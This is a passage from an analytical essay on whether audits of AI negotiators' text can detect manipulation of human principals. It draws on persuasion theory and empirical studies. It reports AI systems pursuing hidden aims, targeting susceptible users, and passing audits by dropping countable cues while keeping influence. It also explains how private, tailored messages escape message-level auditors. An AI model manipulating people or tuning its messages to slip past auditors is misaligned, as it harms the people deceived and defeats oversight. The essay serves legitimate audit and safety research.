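Suppose now that the judge starts at 0.2 while the prosecutor still believes 0.3. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study situations of this kind, where sender and receiver start from different beliefs. After the same incriminating result, this judge's posterior is

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 3/7) = 0.37

She acquits. The investigation that convicts 60 percent of defendants before the first judge never persuades this one.

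A prosecutor who knew the judge's prior was 0.2 would run a stricter investigation that pointed to guilt for only 1/4 of innocent defendants. The judge's posterior would then be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 1/4) = 0.5, and she would convict. Under the prosecutor's own prior of 0.3, the chance of a conviction would rise from 0 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/4, or 47.5 percent.

That comparison overstates the value of knowing the judge, because a prosecutor who was unsure could choose the stricter investigation, which can persuade either one. Suppose each judge is equally likely to get the case. The prosecutor would win 47.5 percent of the time with the stricter investigation, but only 30 percent with the looser one, which can persuade only the first judge. A prosecutor who knew which judge was presiding could win 60 percent of the time before the first and 47.5 percent before the second, an average of 53.75 percent.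 Knowing the judge therefore adds about 6 percentage points to the best win rate possible without knowing.

For a negotiator, the equivalent of the stricter investigation is a stronger case that persuades sceptical and trusting people alike. A large modelling gap matters more when no such case exists, because the evidence is weak and the negotiator's best chance is to find people who will overrate it.

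A sender can also ask the receiver questions and use the answers to decide what to disclose. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) models a receiver with private information about their own type and a sender who can make its disclosures depend on what the receiver reports. In a private chat, a negotiator can do this by asking what worries the other side most.

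### Separate messages to several people

With several principals, the negotiator can also choose who hears what and when. *Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) analyses a sender who wants a group to adopt a product and sends each member a private signal. The best plan depends on how the sender values different combinations of adopters. If each additional adopter is worth more when others have adopted too, the sender should make its recommendations to adopt coincide as much as possible.

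For example, suppose the water company is dealing with two towns that reason perfectly, know its plan and each start with a 0.3 probability that waiting will hurt them. Suppose also that waiting hurts either both towns or neither. The company can get each town to sign in every case where waiting hurts and in 3/7 of the cases where it doesn't, just as the prosecutor could with the judge. If its pipeline is worthless unless both towns sign, the company does best to discourage waiting in the same cases for both, and both then sign 60 percent of the time.

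If the company needs only one town's water, it should vary which town it discourages. When waiting hurts, it discourages both towns. When waiting is harmless, it discourages Ana's town in 3/7 of cases and Ben's in a different 3/7. At least one town then signs in 30 + 30 + 30 = 90 percent of cases. A public announcement could achieve only 60 percent, because both towns would hear the same message and react the same way.

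Each town's message is, on its own, exactly as informative as before, so an auditor who examined one conversation at a time would find no difference between the two plans. Someone who compared the two towns' messages could find one. Under the staggered plan, if only one town has received the discouraging message, waiting must be harmless. Ana and Ben could work this out with one phone call, and an auditor who knew the plan could do so from the logs, without knowing anything about their psychology.

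*Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) studies private signals that leak to other receivers. It also restates Arieli and Babichenko's model by giving each receiver a "persuasion level", which reflects how easily the sender can get that person to act. In the courtroom example, a comparable measure is the share of innocent defendants the prosecutor can get a judge to convict. It is 3/7 for the judge who starts at 0.3 and 1/4 for the one who starts at 0.2.

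### Offering an interpretation

So far the negotiator has influenced people by choosing which facts they hear. It can also offer an interpretation of facts they already have. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, call such an interpretation a model, meaning a claim about how likely the known facts would be under each possible state of the world. They assume people adopt whichever model on offer makes those facts least surprising, given their prior beliefs.

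In the opening example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who thinks all five had the same chance of success, and who initially considered every success rate equally likely, should predict that the sixth will succeed with probability (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57 percent. A persuader suggests that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. The prediction then rises to (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80 percent.

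In the example, the first model is true, but the second, which the persuader proposes, fits the entrepreneur's record better. The chance of that exact sequence of results is 1.7 percent under the true model and 8.3 percent under the persuader's, so the investor adopts the persuader's model. The persuader hasn't added or misreported any data, so a fact-checker would find no error in the record.

Interpretations don't work equally well on everyone. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe a broker who wants two investors, Pat and Oscar, to buy into a fund that had high returns last year. Each will invest if they think the fund is at least 50 percent likely to be good. Pat starts at 20 percent and thinks high returns are moderately good evidence, which raises Pat's estimate to 43 percent. Oscar starts at 40 percent and thinks high returns are no evidence, so Oscar's estimate doesn't change.

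The broker can persuade both men with separate private messages, but no single public message persuades both. In private, the broker tells each of them that good funds always have high returns. It tells Pat that about 19 percent of bad funds also have high returns, which brings his confidence that the fund is good to 57 percent. It tells Oscar that 40 percent of bad funds do, which brings his confidence to about 62 percent. Oscar would reject Pat's version because it makes high returns look rarer than he believes they are. Pat would accept Oscar's version, but his confidence would reach only 38 percent, too low to persuade him.

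A variation in which Pat starts at 25 percent is close to the case of Ana and Ben. Pat would then invest without any persuasion, but the message that persuades Oscar to invest would make Pat decide not to. No one could predict either man's response from the text alone.

In the original version, though, the broker leaves evidence. It told one client that 19 percent of bad funds have high returns and told the other that 40 percent do, and these can't both be true. An auditor who compared the two logs could catch this without knowing either investor's prior. So a negotiator that has to give each principal a different interpretation is easier to audit than one that can send everyone the same sentence and rely on some of them misreading it.

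People who adopt models in this way can end up worse off on average than if nobody had tried to persuade them, because they ignore the persuader's freedom to pick a model after seeing the data. The judge in the courtroom example can't end up worse off on average. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that even social scientists often find it hard to appreciate the dangers of searching data for a pattern that fits. They also assume that people ignore the persuader's incentives, citing evidence that people make too little allowance for them. When they let receivers be more sceptical of biased persuaders, misleading persuasion still worked, and the scepticism made receivers less responsive to good evidence.

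In this model, if a prosecutor and a defence lawyer both offer interpretations and all the evidence is open to interpretation, a juror makes the same decision as they would with no evidence. Similarly, a rival story from the irrigation district might have brought Ben back to 0.3. He would have kept his lease, but he would also have ignored anything the three towns could legitimately teach him.

A persuader who wants people to hold accurate beliefs may do better with a false model than a true one, because the false model can fit past events more closely and is harder for a rival to displace. An auditor who checked only whether explanations were true would flag a negotiator that did this, even though the recipients ended up with accurate beliefs.

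The negotiator doesn't have to know which facts a person will see. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies a persuader who supplies one or more interpretations before the receiver observes anything. The water company's negotiator could tell Ben early on that a higher offer from the district would mean it was desperate and a lower one would mean it was running out of money, so that either offer would count against the district.

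### When people think they are talking to an AI

The weight a person gives a message also depends on who they think sent it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), an interview, describes experiments that Tomaino and Jung published the same year in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. In both conditions, a large language model wrote the replies and was instructed to argue the opposite of the participant's initial view.

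People who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They used fewer negations, fewer words like "but" and "however", and fewer statements defending their own position. Tomaino attributes this to people's beliefs about AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was hard-coded, so arguing with it seemed pointless. But arguing back makes people come up with reasons for their own view, which strengthens it, so people who don't argue back are easier to persuade.

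Three variations support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it could be persuaded, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer.

People who argue less don't necessarily judge worse, because someone who defends a mistaken view with fresh reasons may end up further from the truth than someone who listens. But the experiments do establish that a person's reaction to a message can depend on a label attached to the conversation. An auditor can find out that label more easily than Ben's memory of the failed sale, because the company decides what to tell principals about who is writing to them.

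Results from other studies differ on how much the label matters. Stanford University (2025) reports work by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people were more open to opposing policy positions when they heard that the message came from AI. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes a similar pattern in debates with GPT-4, where people who thought their opponent was an AI changed their opinions more often. But those participants were guessing, and agreeing with their opponent may have made them more likely to guess that it was an AI.

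*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a preregistered experiment in which a language model argued with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief that each of them held. The model reduced their confidence in the belief whether researchers presented it as an AI tool or as a human expert, with no significant difference between the two. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* found that people saw a chatbot labelled as AI as more threatening to their freedom and less neutral than one labelled as human, but found no evidence that the label changed how much they argued back.

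The studies may disagree partly because they compared the AI with different kinds of people. Tomaino's participants compared it with an ordinary fellow participant, whom they might hope to persuade. The 955 people in the conspiracy experiment compared it with an expert, who may seem as hard to persuade as an AI. The topics also differed, and facts can settle a conspiracy theory more easily than a preference for morning exercise.

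People have reasons to argue in a negotiation that they don't have in a chat about exercise. Ben wants better terms, and he can see the company's negotiator change its offers when he pushes. The AI's advantage shrank under similar conditions, so he may resist the negotiator's prices as firmly as he would a person's. He might still be less guarded when the conversation doesn't seem to be about terms, such as when the negotiator mentions what happened to three other towns.

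## What audits of text detect and what they miss

The second step of the argument is that a message-level audit lacks the facts about the recipient that may decide whether a message manipulates. This would matter little if manipulative messages usually look manipulative and cases like Ben's are rare. Researchers can check by having AI systems talk to real people, scoring the transcripts, and comparing the scores with what the people went on to believe or do.

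### Cues, judges and scores

Most text audits begin with a list of cues, which are features of wording that auditors take as signs of manipulation. A judge, either a person or a language model, marks the cues in each message, and the auditor turns the marks into a score. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, and sowing doubt about either the person's surroundings or their own perception. A model's score is the share of its responses that contain at least one cue.

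Some of these definitions depend on facts that the text doesn't contain. An appeal to fear, for instance, has to exaggerate a real danger or invent one, so the judge must know how big the danger is. If three towns did hold out and end up with less, the negotiator's sentence neither exaggerates nor invents a danger, and a judge who follows the definition should pass it in both chats.

Language-model judges also make mistakes on the text itself. Akbulut and colleagues' judge was right 94.8 percent of the time on responses that outside experts had labelled as clear examples. They then had pairs of lay raters label responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, many of them borderline. The judge's accuracy against those labels was 57.3 percent. Unreliable human labels may partly explain the lower figure. On a small sample of the borderline cases, experts agreed with the judge slightly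 more than chance would produce (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and with the lay raters no more than chance (−0.046).

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark on the same pattern, except that it scores whole dialogues instead of single messages. In each of its 1,000 scenarios, a simulated user asks for advice, for example about a purchase or a career choice. The model under test gets a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. After four rounds of conversation, a judge model rates the dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, such as fabrication, false urgency and excessive flattery. Four of the 13 models tested averaged more than 30 points out of 150.

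CogManip's judge sees more than a message-level auditor because it also reads the reasoning that the model writes privately before each reply. Without that reasoning, some strategies would be hard to score, such as posing as neutral while steering the user towards a fixed conclusion, which may leave no trace in the reply. The judge is also instructed to count a single extra sentence of empathy if the private reasoning shows a purpose behind it.

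The same judge rates how well the simulated user kept its independence, and that rating falls steeply as the manipulation score rises (correlation −0.89). This correlation does not by itself show that the text of a conversation is a good guide to its effect, because one judge produces both ratings from one reading, and the "user" is a language model instructed to waver 30 to 60 percent of the time when the AI hits a weakness. The correlation is also calculated from 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, which smooth out differences between individual conversations. When human annotators scored 1,680 of the dialogues, their standardised scores correlated with the judge's at only 0.459.

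### Detection scores and real changes of belief

Results with real people are very different. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 people in the US and the UK to talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They based the study on PUPPET, their taxonomy of emotional manipulation. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Participants rated the statement again after 5 to 10 exchanges with GPT-4o.

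Of the six conditions, two gave the assistant a harmful hidden aim, such as serving a commercial interest, two gave it a prosocial hidden aim, and two gave it no hidden aim and had it offer balanced advice. In each pair, one assistant used a profile of the participant and the other gave generic answers. At every turn, the assistants with hidden aims could choose from three manipulative tactics, drawn at random from a longer list, or use none.

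Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, counting moves in either direction. The median change was near zero because people moved both ways. Still, the harmful aims roughly doubled the odds that a participant would shift towards the harmful belief.

Shen and colleagues then ran prompts from earlier detection tools on all 1,035 conversations, which produced nine scores for each. Eight of the scores had correlations between −0.049 and 0.039 with the size of the belief shift, which is indistinguishable from zero. The ninth, a rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in how people ranked by size of shift. A fair, well-argued case would also earn a high rating on this measure.

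These figures rule out treating the tools' scores as a measure of effect, but they don't show that the tools fail to detect manipulation. The comparison used the absolute size of the shift, so a 20-point move away from the assistant's aim counted the same as a 20-point move towards it. And if balanced advice changes minds about as much as advice with a hidden aim, even a perfect detector of hidden aims would correlate with the shift at about zero. Some of the prompts also came from work on very different material, such as film dialogue and courtroom transcripts.

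Human readers did better at a different task, judging whether the assistant was pursuing a hidden aim. Shen and colleagues had two trained annotators check a sample of the conversations to see whether the assistant had followed its instructions. On a 5-point scale for pursuit of the aim, conversations with a hidden aim averaged 4.54 and neutral ones 1.42. The annotators also agreed much more about whether the assistant was pursuing its aim (0.80) than about which tactic it was using in a given turn (0.47). However, they rated pursuit of the aim in only 17 conversations, and doing so presumably requires knowing what the aim is. An auditor who has the log but not the negotiator's prompt might not know that.

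### Predicting the change from the transcript

Shen and colleagues also had four language models predict each participant's final rating. The models received the conversation, the belief statement and the participant's starting rating. In a second run, the models also received the participant's profile, which covered age, education, income, line of work, hobbies, attitudes to AI, personality scores, moral values and life goals.

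| Predictor | Correlation with actual shift | Same, with profile | Average error in points | Same, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 0.453 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 | 0.430 | 16.6 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 0.410 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.384 | 0.424 | 15.6 | 15.3 |
| Guessing "no change" for everyone | none | none | 15.7 | 15.7 |

The last row follows from the average shift of 15.7 points, because always guessing "no change" would be wrong by that much on average. Without the profiles, only GPT-4o clearly beat this guess, and two of the models did worse. The models' root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses more heavily, was 20 to 22 points. Guessing the average shift for everyone would have scored about 22. So the models' predictions gave some indication of who would move more than whom, but they were poor estimates of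 how far a given person would move.

The models estimated the average shift across everyone more accurately. GPT-4o underestimated it by 1.3 points and Llama overestimated it by 2.8. An auditor with a tool like this could estimate a negotiator's average effect on a thousand people better than its effect on Ben. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

A correlation of 0.46 looks like a large improvement on 0.137, but the two numbers aren't comparable. The predictors were aiming at the direction of the shift as well as its size, and they had the starting rating, which the detectors lacked. That rating is informative even without the conversation. Someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up and a lot to move down, and anyone who placed the slider carelessly the first time will tend to drift back the second. If the ratings before and after are equally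 spread out and have a correlation of ρ with each other, the starting rating alone has a correlation with the shift of

−√((1 − ρ)/2)

If ρ is 0.65, a plausible value for two ratings of the same belief, this comes to −0.42, about as strong as the models' predictions. Shen and colleagues did not test predictions based on the starting rating alone, so it is unclear how much the conversation text contributed to the models' predictions.

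The profiles improved DeepSeek's correlations but made little difference to the other models'. Because the profiles were generic, this result does not refute the first step of the argument, that a message's effect depends on its recipient and so knowing more about the recipient should help. A profile of Ben might have described him as conscientious, prone to worry and in his fifties, but it would not have mentioned the failed sale.

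Even the models without profiles had the recipient's starting belief, which came from asking the person directly, and everything the person had typed in the chat. A message-level audit has neither. The experiment therefore tests how much questionnaire results add to these two quite specific kinds of information. It suggests that an auditor shouldn't expect much from buying demographic data, but it doesn't show how much a relevant piece of someone's history would help.

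### Cue rates and outcomes in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues' experiments were much larger, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. A third of them read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them in one direction. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative cues with half of this group. With the other half, they told it to pursue the goal without deceiving the participant or inventing misinformation.

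King (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, presented the findings as a matter of AI misuse, which fits the condition with explicit instructions. The water company's negotiator may be closer to the other condition, because it has a goal but perhaps nobody told it to frighten anyone.

In the policy experiments, 30.3 percent of the model's responses contained at least one cue under explicit instruction, compared with 8.8 percent without it. An audit of the text alone would have rated the two versions very differently. Yet 14.7 percent of participants donated part of their bonus to the cause after talking with the explicitly instructed version, and 14.6 percent did after talking with the other. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts. A belief "strengthened" if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of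 the scale it already favoured, and "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint to the side the model or the cards promoted.

| Outcome | Information cards | Goal only | Goal and explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, preference strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, preference flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
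| Health, preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, preference flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Explicit instruction made people significantly more likely to strengthen an investment preference and to switch supplements. In the health experiments, the version with only a goal did no better than the cards at changing people's preferences and did worse at strengthening them.

The extra cues may not explain those differences. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had validated their judge only there, and in that domain explicit instruction made no significant difference to any outcome. The cue rates in the finance and health conversations are unknown. Only one of the two versions was told not to deceive, so false claims about a supplement could also have caused the differences.

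Individual cues had mixed associations with outcomes. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt showed less change in the direction the model was pushing, while those in which it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information showed more. CogManip found the opposite pattern for fear. The strategy most strongly associated with its simulated users giving in was "emotional blackmail", which includes hinting at catastrophe to amplify fear.

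Fear may put real people off, or the model may have used fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting. The correlations don't show which explanation is right, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests. Either way, an auditor who measured harm to participants by counting fear and guilt appeals would have had the sign wrong in this experiment.

Simulated people may also distort the cue rates. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with language models playing a part, the share of responses with cues rose from 30.3 to 64.5 percent under explicit instruction and from 8.8 to 22.3 percent without it. They think this is because simulated participants interact differently from real ones. A benchmark with no human users can compare models, but its scores may not reliably show what the same models would write to Ana.

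Outcomes in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on policy and health, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. This supports the first step of the argument at the level of populations, but only loosely, because the comparisons pooled all the conditions, including the information cards, and each country had its own policy questions. They show that people in different countries responded differently to the whole task, but not that they respond differently to the same manipulative message. Even so, a regulator in India has reason not to rely on results from the UK.

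### A hidden aim without a list of tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested more directly whether recognisable tactics add anything. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked with one of three assistants for at least 10 turns, and rated the options again. The first assistant was neutral. The second had a hidden aim and earned points for steering people to a particular harmful option. The third had the same aim plus a list of established manipulation strategies.

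In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option 42.3 percent of the time when the assistant had only a hidden aim, 41.5 percent when it also had the added strategies, and 12.8 percent when it was neutral. In the purchase scenarios, the rate was around 60 percent with either manipulative assistant and about half that with the neutral one.

With 233 people spread over six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the strategies. Even the assistant without the list was told to consider the user's emotions and the vulnerabilities that came with their personality before choosing how to reply, so it may have worked out tactics of its own. The result therefore doesn't show that giving an assistant only a goal is enough, but it does suggest that a company can get most of the effect without writing down a tactic that an auditor could find in the prompt.

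The strategies made the assistant's hidden aim easier to notice. In the purchase tasks, nobody with the neutral assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 percent of people whose assistant had only the hidden aim and 28.9 percent of those whose assistant also had the strategies. Most people in each group rated their assistant as helpful.

The strategies that the assistant preferred are also hard to detect with a list of cues. It used charm and what Sabour and colleagues call pleasure induction far more than guilt or urgency. In the emotional scenarios, pleasure induction appeared in 45.8 percent of its responses and guilt trips in 5.1 percent. None of the eight cues in the Google DeepMind study covers being pleasant. CogManip's list does include excessive empathy and flattery, but an auditor who flagged every kind sentence would also flag good customer service and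 most of the warm agents in the negotiation competition.

### The case for reading the text

Text audits still have value. Shen and colleagues say that spotting deceptive language and unethical tactics is worthwhile whether or not it predicts belief change. Belief shift does not measure manipulation. In the arithmetic for Ana and Ben, the sentence about the three towns justified a shift of 9 points, and a good engineer's report could justify one of 50. A detector whose scores closely tracked belief shift would flag good arguments along with bad ones. Telling the two apart in outcome data is a separate problem.

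Manipulation can also occur without a measurable shift. If Ben had already been inclined to sign and the negotiator had frightened him out of checking the lease, his rating might not have changed.

Akbulut and colleagues give a moral reason for counting attempts. They distinguish harm in the process, where the model tries to get around someone's reasoning, from harm in the outcome. On their view, the process wrongs people even when it fails, so a negotiator that invents a deadline wrongs Ana even if she doesn't believe it. Those who define manipulation by what the sender attempts would agree, and so would many people who have no theory of manipulation but object to being lied to. Counting attempts is also practical, because testers can reliably observe a system's behaviour before it goes on sale, when its effects on the public haven't happened yet.

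An auditor needs to know little about the recipient to judge lies and threats, such as Inject+Voss's false assurance of secrecy. An auditor can catch an invented deadline by comparing the log with the company's records, which requires evidence beyond the text but no knowledge of Ben's psychology. A threat to cut off a town's existing supply if it talks to other buyers would be objectionable whoever read it.

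Whether a text audit is enough depends on the rule the auditor enforces. If a company policy forbids false urgency outright, a flagged message establishes a violation. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, however, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An auditor enforcing it needs evidence of actual or likely harm, and a cue score is very weak evidence of either.

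### What a text audit can certify

A text audit can establish that messages contain particular lies, threats or tactics. It is less reliable for ruling them out, because judges do badly on borderline cases and a checklist covers only what its writers thought of.

With enough logs, a text audit can also help reveal how a negotiator is set up. If we use the cue rates from the policy experiments and assume for simplicity that responses are independent, a conversation with five responses would contain at least one cue 84 percent of the time under explicit instruction and 37 percent of the time without it. A single flagged conversation is therefore weak evidence of such an instruction. But over 100 responses, about 30 would contain cues with the instruction and about 9 without it, a difference large enough that an auditor could probably detect that a company had told its negotiator to use these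 cues.

A low rate of manipulative cues doesn't prove that recipients kept their judgement. The version of Gemini given only a goal would have shown far fewer manipulative cues than the other version, but in the policy experiments it changed beliefs and raised donations about as much. Some or all of that effect may have been fair persuasion, but the text scores don't show how much. When people differ in how they take a message, a text audit also can't establish whether a particular recipient was manipulated, however good the judge is at reading the text.

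Using cue scores as a pass mark could also change what negotiators write. Developers would train out the appeals to fear and guilt that auditors count, and the Google DeepMind correlations suggest that negotiators might lose little influence as a result. A negotiator could then pass the audit and still send Ben a true sentence about three towns.

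## Whether a negotiator can know a principal better than the auditor does

The third step of the argument is that a superhuman negotiator can predict how a principal will react better than the auditor can. One objection is that an auditor with the full transcript also sees the principal's replies, so it shares much of the negotiator's evidence. The auditor also has evidence the negotiator lacked, because it reads the chat afterwards. The negotiator had to predict how the sentence about the three towns would affect Ben, but the auditor can see what he did next.

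How far the objection succeeds depends on where the negotiator's advantage comes from.

### Five possible sources of a modelling gap

| Source | How it could work with Ben | What changes when the auditor has every log |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data | The company's file records the failed sale | Nothing, because the file isn't in the logs |
| Chosen questions | A choice between less money today and more in six months shows how badly he wants the matter closed | The auditor sees his answer but can't ask a follow-up |
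| Real-time reactions | He takes four minutes to reply, or types an objection and deletes it | Little, unless the company records timing and drafts |
| The other principal's words | Ana mentions that Ben's council blamed him for the failed sale | The auditor has the remark too |
| Better inference | His replies get shorter whenever delay comes up | The auditor has the same replies but may miss the pattern |

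Some arithmetic shows how much the logs can help. Suppose again that the sentence misleads 30 percent of town representatives, largely because some of them have been through a failed sale. One in five has, and the sentence misleads 90 percent of that group but only 15 percent of the others. The overall rate is still 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30 percent.

An auditor who has only the sentence is still wrong about at least 30 recipients in 100. An auditor who also has the company's file can flag the copies sent to the 20 people with a failed sale. This auditor would be wrong about 2 of those 20 and 12 of the other 80, or 14 in all.

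Now suppose the auditor has full logs but no file, and half of the 20 people with a failed sale mention it in the chat. The auditor flags those 10 and is wrong about 1. It passes the other 90 and is wrong about 21, including 9 who had a failed sale but didn't mention it. The total is 22 errors, halfway between 30 and 14. If nothing else in the logs distinguishes the people who didn't mention their failed sale, a better auditor would also be wrong about 22.

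### What people give away in ordinary writing

Usually something else does distinguish people. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of getting GPT-4o to infer personal details from someone's posts. On synthetic posts by 269 invented users, the three methods got 86.7 to 88.7 percent of the details right, across eight attributes including income, occupation and place of birth. On the real comment histories of 208 Reddit users, the paper tested only age and sex, and the simplest method, which gives the model the whole history at once, got 92.1 percent right.

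The marking was fairly lenient, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the person's age. The histories were also long, averaging 450 comments per user, and the evidence GraphProfiler cited for a guess typically came from about 3 percent of those comments. A chat about water rights might have only 20 messages and contain no such evidence.

The simplest method did very well, which is good news for an auditor. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) likewise found that elaborate prompting helps less when the underlying model is stronger, as with GPT-5. A regulator with a good model may not need the company's techniques to find what the text contains.

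Knowing someone's age and income is still far from knowing what frightens them, though. Knowing their personality comes a little closer, but personality is harder to infer. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a system that Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke developed using more than 3 million job interview transcripts. Its estimates of personality traits had an average correlation of 0.37 with the actual scores, which leaves about 86 percent of the variation between people unexplained.

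The web might contain the relevant fact even if the log doesn't. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave AI agents summaries of what 338 people had written on the forum Hacker News, with names and links removed, and asked the agents to identify them. The agents correctly identified 67 percent of the people, and 90 percent of the identifications they offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These people had all linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than someone who wants to stay hidden. In another test, with material closer to a negotiation log, the agents appear to have identified 9 of 33 scientists, each from a single interview transcript.

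Lermen and colleagues think that a skilled human investigator would recognise the same clues, and that AI mainly makes the search cheaper. An auditor can pay for that search as easily as a negotiator can. If a local newspaper covered Ben's failed sale, both can find the article. The negotiator's lasting advantage comes from private records, such as the company's own file.

### Working out how far the other side will go

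In a negotiation, the most valuable thing to know about someone is often the worst deal they would accept. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested whether a conversation reveals this. They wrote profiles of six fictional consumers, hinting at spending limits from $50 to $500 for a pair of headphones without stating a figure. An AI agent shopped for each consumer. A model that had taken no part in the conversation then read the transcript and estimated the most the consumer would pay.

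On average, the estimates rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar in the intended limit and missed it by $48. When Alavi and Nozari deleted every mention of the consumer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the transcripts, the estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar. The reader could infer the limit from how the agent shopped, such as whether it weighed a $40 difference at length. Agents that had a secret budget but no profile revealed much less, and the estimates rose by only 21 cents per dollar.

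This strongly supports the objection, because the reader had only the log. But the shoppers were language models playing a type consistently. A well-paid consultant who hates spending money would be harder to read, and so would Ben, who had a good alternative but bargained as if he had none.

Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, simulated six parties negotiating over a sports facility and had one party estimate what each of the others wanted. Its squared error was 16 percent lower when it used the others' statements as well as their offers. Every party could see all the offers and statements, so the result doesn't measure the advantage of hearing Ana in private. The method also assumes statements are broadly truthful and doesn't estimate anyone's walk-away point.

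A negotiator can ask about what it can't infer, or learn it from how the other side responds to offers. Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, describes how Walmart's early negotiating chatbot, a scripted system from 2022, gave suppliers a menu of discounts, payment terms and notice periods, partly because the company didn't know which of these they cared about. Eidenmüller expects later systems to profile the other side in real time, and expects large businesses to keep the advantage because they have the data and can afford the best tools.

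People can also reveal a lot without feeling questioned. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan and Such, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 participants, in which chatbots designed to draw out personal information got significantly more of it than ordinary ones. The most effective strategies were social and also kept people's sense of risk low. Whatever Ben reveals this way is in the log. But the negotiator asked about what it needed for the deal, so an auditor who wants to know whether Ben was frightened may find that the subject never came up.

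### Reactions that stay out of the log

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets talk with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size at every turn. Participants who didn't yet know about this rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the whole experiment, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

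An auditor with the transcripts would have seen that the chatbot asked fewer questions when it had the measurements, but not what it was responding to. However, Wei and colleagues removed the measurements together with an instruction to infer the person's state and adapt to it, so the instruction may have caused some of the effect. The experiment was also small, and few negotiators have access to pulse data.

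A text chat offers cruder signals, such as the length of a pause. These are easy to store, unlike Ben's memories, so a regulator could close most of this gap by requiring companies to log everything their negotiator receives.

### Finding the few who are susceptible

A negotiator can exploit some people without knowing much about them, as long as it can recognise who a tactic works on. Training can teach it to do this without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users with harmful urges, such as the urge to use drugs. Most users approved of sound advice, but some approved when the model encouraged the urge.

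Even when only 2 percent of users were of the second kind, the model learned to identify them from their background information. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In the main experiment, the descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible, but the model still targeted them when the researchers removed those hints. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model scored the same as before training, probably because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered this behavior.

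The users were simulated, and the researchers chose the 2 percent figure, so the result doesn't show how many real people a model could exploit this way. Unlike in Ben's case, the model sent susceptible users different words from everyone else, and those words were often plainly harmful. Language-model judges could recognise the overt cases when shown the conversations.

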